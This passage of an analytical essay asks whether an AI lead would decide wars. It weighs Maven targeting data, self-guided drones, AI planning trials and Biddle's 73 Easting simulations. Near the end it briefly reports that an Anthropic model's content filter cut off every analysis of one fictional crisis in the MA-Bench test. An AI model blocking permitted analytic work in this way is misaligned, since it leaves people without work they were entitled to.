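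Dubach (2026) argues in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that nuclear weapons were easier to keep exclusive than AI, because they need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments can control. An AI model is a file that a thief can copy, and the methods for building one spread through published papers. Even a real monopoly may bring less power than expected. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The Americans had only about 50 bombs at the time, however, so their monopoly was weak.

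Policy also affects how long a lead lasts. By Dubach's count, most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had come true or were on track by May 2026, while his political ones mostly had not. The US government had not taken over the leading AI companies, and it had loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that Chinese companies obtained restricted chips through smuggling, and that even if American companies pull ahead again, China has shown it can close a gap quickly. The narrow gap of 2026 fits Aschenbrenner's warning that the American lead would disappear without much better security, but it makes a lead of two or three years less likely.

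Others doubt that being first matters so much. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, treats a sudden "wonder weapon" as something the United States should prepare for. It also points out that how well institutions adopted a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further and argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. It explicitly leaves out military uses, so it is only indirect evidence against Aschenbrenner. War can also speed up adoption, as it did with drones in Ukraine.

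Military writers are divided as well. In the *Modern War Journal* (2026), published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, the editors write that "Innovation does not equal advantage", and that technology without doctrine makes an army vulnerable. This is close to Biddle's view of 1991. Ben Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, thinks that such reasoning will fail once machines surpass human thinking. He calls such AI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, and borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison with the move from atomic to thermonuclear bombs.

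Zweibelson's scenario is less favourable to the leading country than his thesis. An American company announces the breakthrough in late 2026, and China follows in 2027, partly through theft. Both countries then make enormous progress, and the United States builds a defence that can stop any incoming missile. In 2030 their AI systems attack each other and within hours leave nearly all advanced technology unusable. The United States does not win despite its lead of about a year, because China has time to build its own system.

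## What an AI lead could change: weapons, skill and error

In 1991 an army could buy technology, but it had to build skill through years of training. AI could blur that distinction, because software can guide a weapon, plan an attack, monitor a front or show a crew where to dig. Results like that of 1991 would become more common if AI improved weapons and attackers' skill, but rarer if it reduced defenders' mistakes.

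### Finding and hitting targets faster

American forces now plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar tracks and other reports on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, image-recognition models mark possible targets and a person checks them. Maven then compares the aircraft and missiles that could strike each target by time, distance and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

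Most of the public evidence concerns speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the best American targeting team of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could work about 33 times as fast.

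American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents and does not explain how the earlier rate was measured. David Deptula, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, later counted about 150 targets in the plan for its first day, excluding army units. But few aircraft could drop guided bombs in 1991 and nearly all can now, so Maven can't account for the whole increase since 1991.

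The pace also fell after the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Once pilots have struck the targets planners prepared in advance, the pace depends on aircraft, weapons and the supply of new targets as well as on fast analysis.

Much less is public about accuracy. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. It also cites media reports that the first day's targets included a school in a former military complex. Critics blame overreliance on AI for such errors, while the White House said all the targets were legitimate military targets.

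#### Hidden vehicles

In Biddle's simulations, the Iraqis did well only when American sights could not detect their tanks, so automated detection matters more to his theory than faster targeting does. In February 2024 Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the AI system Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since then, but gives no newer detection rate.

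Software that is worse than a person at recognising a tank can still find more tanks, because it can examine more pictures. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its pictures. If analysts recognise about 80 per cent of the tanks they look at but have time for only a tenth of the pictures, they will find about 8 per cent of all the tanks photographed. Software that examines every picture could find 60 per cent. It would also raise many false alarms, and decoys fooled trained aircrews in 1991. The 60 per cent figure is probably too high for tanks that are dug in or under nets.

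The analyst Michael O'Hanlon says armies in Ukraine can hardly move unobserved anywhere along a 600-mile front. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, which discusses his work, cautions that this revolution in close fighting is not the same as a revolution in how armies should be built. So many drones fly over the front that people watching their video could account for much of the effect without AI.

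#### Drones that steer themselves

An ordinary small attack drone needs a radio link to its pilot until it hits. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because the drone is flying low and jammers near the target drown out the signal. With self-guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen, and software tracks its image and steers the drone without the link. The pilot also needs less skill.

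In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar put the share of drones that hit their targets at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with software guidance. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 per cent by mid-2024 for the Lancet, a larger attack drone, according to an article published by the US Army War College. These figures come from people close to the weapons' users, so they may be too high.

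If the figures are even roughly right, far fewer soldiers would reach the front. In the model used earlier, 37 per cent of soldiers cross a watched zone 15 kilometres deep. If self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 30 to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, the loss rate would be 2.5 times as high and only 8 per cent would get across. Jamming, one of the better defences against drones, would no longer offer much protection.

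### Plans written in seconds

The US Air Force has compared human planners with AI tools in a series of exercises called DASH. In DASH-1, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense, officers using software produced three times as many valid solutions, and the software made errors about as often as people did. In DASH-2, planners had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked.

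DASH-3 had better results on quality. The tools took up to 90 per cent less time than traditional methods, and 97 per cent of the best tool's recommendations were viable, according to Breaking Defense (2026). At least one tool made fewer errors than the human planners. All these results come from the Air Force's own statements, and evaluators judged the plans without an enemy trying to defeat them.

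Army experiments have concentrated on mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require, what it knows and what could go wrong before anyone proposes a plan. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students took about five hours to do the analysis the traditional way. Two others built AI agents, gave them the same orders and finished in two hours, using about four person-hours instead of 70.

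An instructor and a student at the college, who wrote the article, rated the AI team's briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding the slides that relied on maps. The agents wrote clearer mission statements than the students did, but they could not draw maps, and they left out risk assessments because of gaps in their instructions. This was a single trial, and the two writers scored it themselves.

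A larger test gave less flattering results. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 AI models ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents with gaps and contradictions. Another AI model graded their analyses against 1,257 pass-or-fail items written by experts. It agreed with four qualified planners about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately well.

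The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. On average, models passed 58 per cent of the items that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that called for a judgement no document contained. They were weakest at identifying what a commander would need to know (31 per cent) and when he would have to decide (38 per cent). Each analysis also contained three to five of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating a doubtful report as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test human staffs, so the study doesn't show whether officers would do better or worse than the best model.

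Fighting an opponent is harder than analysing a document. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports on a language-model agent that played a computer war game against scripted opponents. Over 16 scenarios, it won 63 per cent of its games against the blue side's script and 19 per cent against the red side's. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but the scripts were fairly simple opponents.

Some units have used AI planning tools in the field. During an exercise in Louisiana, a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, according to three of the division's officers writing for the Modern War Institute. In one case an AI tool turned a transcript of the staff's discussion into a first draft within 30 minutes, which saved the officers the writing but left the decisions to them.

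These results cover only part of the skill that mattered in 1991. Faster staff work would have done little for the cavalry's gunnery or its tight formation at 73 Easting. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) argues that enthusiasm for AI planning has outpaced results, and that success depends mostly on whether institutions change their procedures. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) notes that how these tools affect officers' thinking and decisions is still unexplored.

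### A defender that makes fewer mistakes

AI could also help the weaker side, and two of the Iraqi mistakes at 73 Easting look easy for a machine to prevent. A sensor could report an approaching enemy automatically, and software could raise an alarm if the sensor went silent.

Ukraine already has a cheap warning network against drones. In 2024 General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, said it had nearly 10,000 microphones costing $400 to $500 each, or at most $5 million in total. Computers work out each drone's course from the sound and pass it to gun crews, who shot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack. Microphones would have been less useful at 73 Easting, where the wind blew at 40 miles an hour, so a defender there would also have needed other sensors.

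Advice on concealment looks just as feasible. A language model trained on the manuals can explain how to dig a ramp for a tank, and a crew could photograph its position from a drone to see what the enemy would see. Small Wars Journal describes a war game at the staff college in November 2025 in which AI helped novice planners apply military doctrine in more depth. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to an army using AI to supply skill it lacks, though the novices were officers at an American staff college.

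The benefits of an AI adviser would have limits. In MA-Bench, 60 per cent of the models' failures on required points were outright omissions, so an AI adviser might leave out the same things as an inexperienced staff. Iraq already had manuals, and its soldiers would still have had to dig the ramps, lay the mines and act on the alarm. The officers who lied to Baghdad about their strength could also have given a computer the same false reports.

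An AI lead could also have a larger effect. Software cannot stage a coup, so a ruler who fears one might let it make decisions that he would never leave to a captain. If that worked, his army could gain some of the benefits of skill without the political risk, but no war has tested this.

### 73 Easting as a worked illustration

The simulations of 73 Easting contained no AI, but they can illustrate how these effects might combine. Compared with the base case, correcting both Iraqi mistakes in Biddle's simulations raised American losses from two vehicles to almost 50 and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. Warning alone made no real difference, so a system that only kept watch would not have reduced Iraqi losses meaningfully.

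The earlier formula for these losses can include AI on both sides. Let p be the chance that the defenders are properly dug in and w the chance that a warning reaches them. Let h be the chance that the attacker's sensors find the dug-in tanks anyway, in which case digging in achieves nothing. If these chances are independent, average American losses are:

L ≈ 2 + 3p(1 − h) + 45p(1 − h)w

| Illustrative case | p | w | h | American vehicles lost |
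|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi mistakes as in the base case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI keeps watch, tanks stay above ground | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AI helps with both, and each works half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| AI helps with both, and each works 80 per cent of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 33 |
| The same, but American AI finds hidden tanks half the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18 |
| The same, but American AI finds them nine times in ten | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 |

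An attacker's AI lead would make almost no difference against an army like Iraq's, because the Americans lost only two vehicles without one. It would matter much more against a competent defender.

A defender that alone had AI could raise the attacker's losses many times over, even without better tanks. If both sides had AI, the result would depend mostly on whether hiding forces or finding them improved faster.

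The table probably overstates how well the weak army would do, because the simulated Iraqis already shot as well as Americans. A real army like Iraq's would also need help with its gunnery. Self-guiding weapons might make up for some of that weakness, but they would not repair broken vehicles or coordinate a counterattack.

### Whether only one side would have it

AI models are spreading quickly. The best open-weight model in MA-Bench, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored 0.505 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.514, and the leader, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574. Each score is uncertain by about 0.08, so a government that downloaded GLM-5.3 for free would have a planning assistant close to the best on sale. Russia built the Lancet under sanctions, using smuggled American chips for its guidance.

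Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, doesn't expect the United States to have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it had in stealth and precision weapons. He thinks cheap drones and AI will let small states and armed groups do more damage. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) also describes AI technologies as spreading widely. But a speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, called this "a have, have-not world" and wanted the West to have capabilities that nobody else did.

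A system like Maven is much harder to copy than an AI model. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, including satellites and aircraft that few countries own. A weak army could probably afford an automatic alarm and an AI adviser on digging in, but not a way to watch a whole theatre. On this evidence, cheap AI would help a poor country defend its own positions more than it would help it attack.

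The country with the best AI may not have it available to its forces. Anthropic's Claude was the language model inside Maven when the war with Iran began. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A Pentagon official admitted that the department had depended on a single AI supplier. In MA-Bench, the content filter of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every analysis of one crisis and four of five analyses of another.

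### When the gap is too large for skill

The main objection to Biddle's theory is that a large enough technological gap would make the defender's countermeasures useless. Digging in doesn't protect troops if sensors can still find them, and an outpost is useless if the enemy can disable every radio and cable behind it. In the table, American losses fall back towards two as h approaches 1, however skilled the defenders are.

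In Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Eric Schmidt, whose company makes drones for Ukraine, calls AI and drones "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". But he compares the future front line to the no man's land of the First World War, which fits two armies with similar weapons rather than one with a great lead. Mandle (2026) calls unmanned systems an evolution that has not made conventional forces obsolete.

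Earlier predictions of this kind have a poor record. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Biddle's 2004 list of inventions whose effect on war people at first overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The list is a good reason to distrust early enthusiasm, but weaker evidence that no invention can overwhelm a skilled army. Biddle chose the cases to show overestimates, and the machine gun and the aeroplane did change how armies fight.

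Biddle accepts that skill has limits. In his 1997 reply to his critics, he wrote that the Coalition, with its superior skill, would probably have had equally low losses if both sides had used American equipment of 1991. Equal equipment at the 1967 level would not have kept losses that low. He added that "Gross inferiority in either era would surely have been disabling", so even the Coalition's skill could not have made up for weapons that were far too old. The same must apply to a skilled defender.

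Biddle does not say how large a technology gap counts as gross. His example is an Iraqi army of 2091 facing American troops with the weapons of 1991. In his simulations, Iraqis who nearly matched American skill held their own with T-72s that were at most 12 years behind the M1A1. The gap at which skill stops helping is probably somewhere between 12 and 100 years, and evidence from the Gulf War does not narrow the range further.

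By the formula used earlier for Aschenbrenner's argument, if AI made military research ten times as fast, a country would need a head start of about 11 years to get a hundred years ahead. With a head start of six months, research would have to run about 200 times as fast as normal. But a gap of 30 or 40 years might be enough, and that would take a proportionately shorter head start or smaller speedup.

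In 1996 Biddle also wrote that his conclusions rested on the technology of 1991, and that future weapons might change battle enough to invalidate those conclusions. But in 2018 The Diplomat used his work to argue that human skill would matter more as armies adopted autonomous weapons. That follows if AI works like a thermal sight, which helps soldiers exploit an enemy's mistakes but cannot prevent their own, but not if AI supplies most of the skill itself. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are closer to The Diplomat's view, since the AI tools wrote plans very quickly but were weakest at the judgements a commander most needs.
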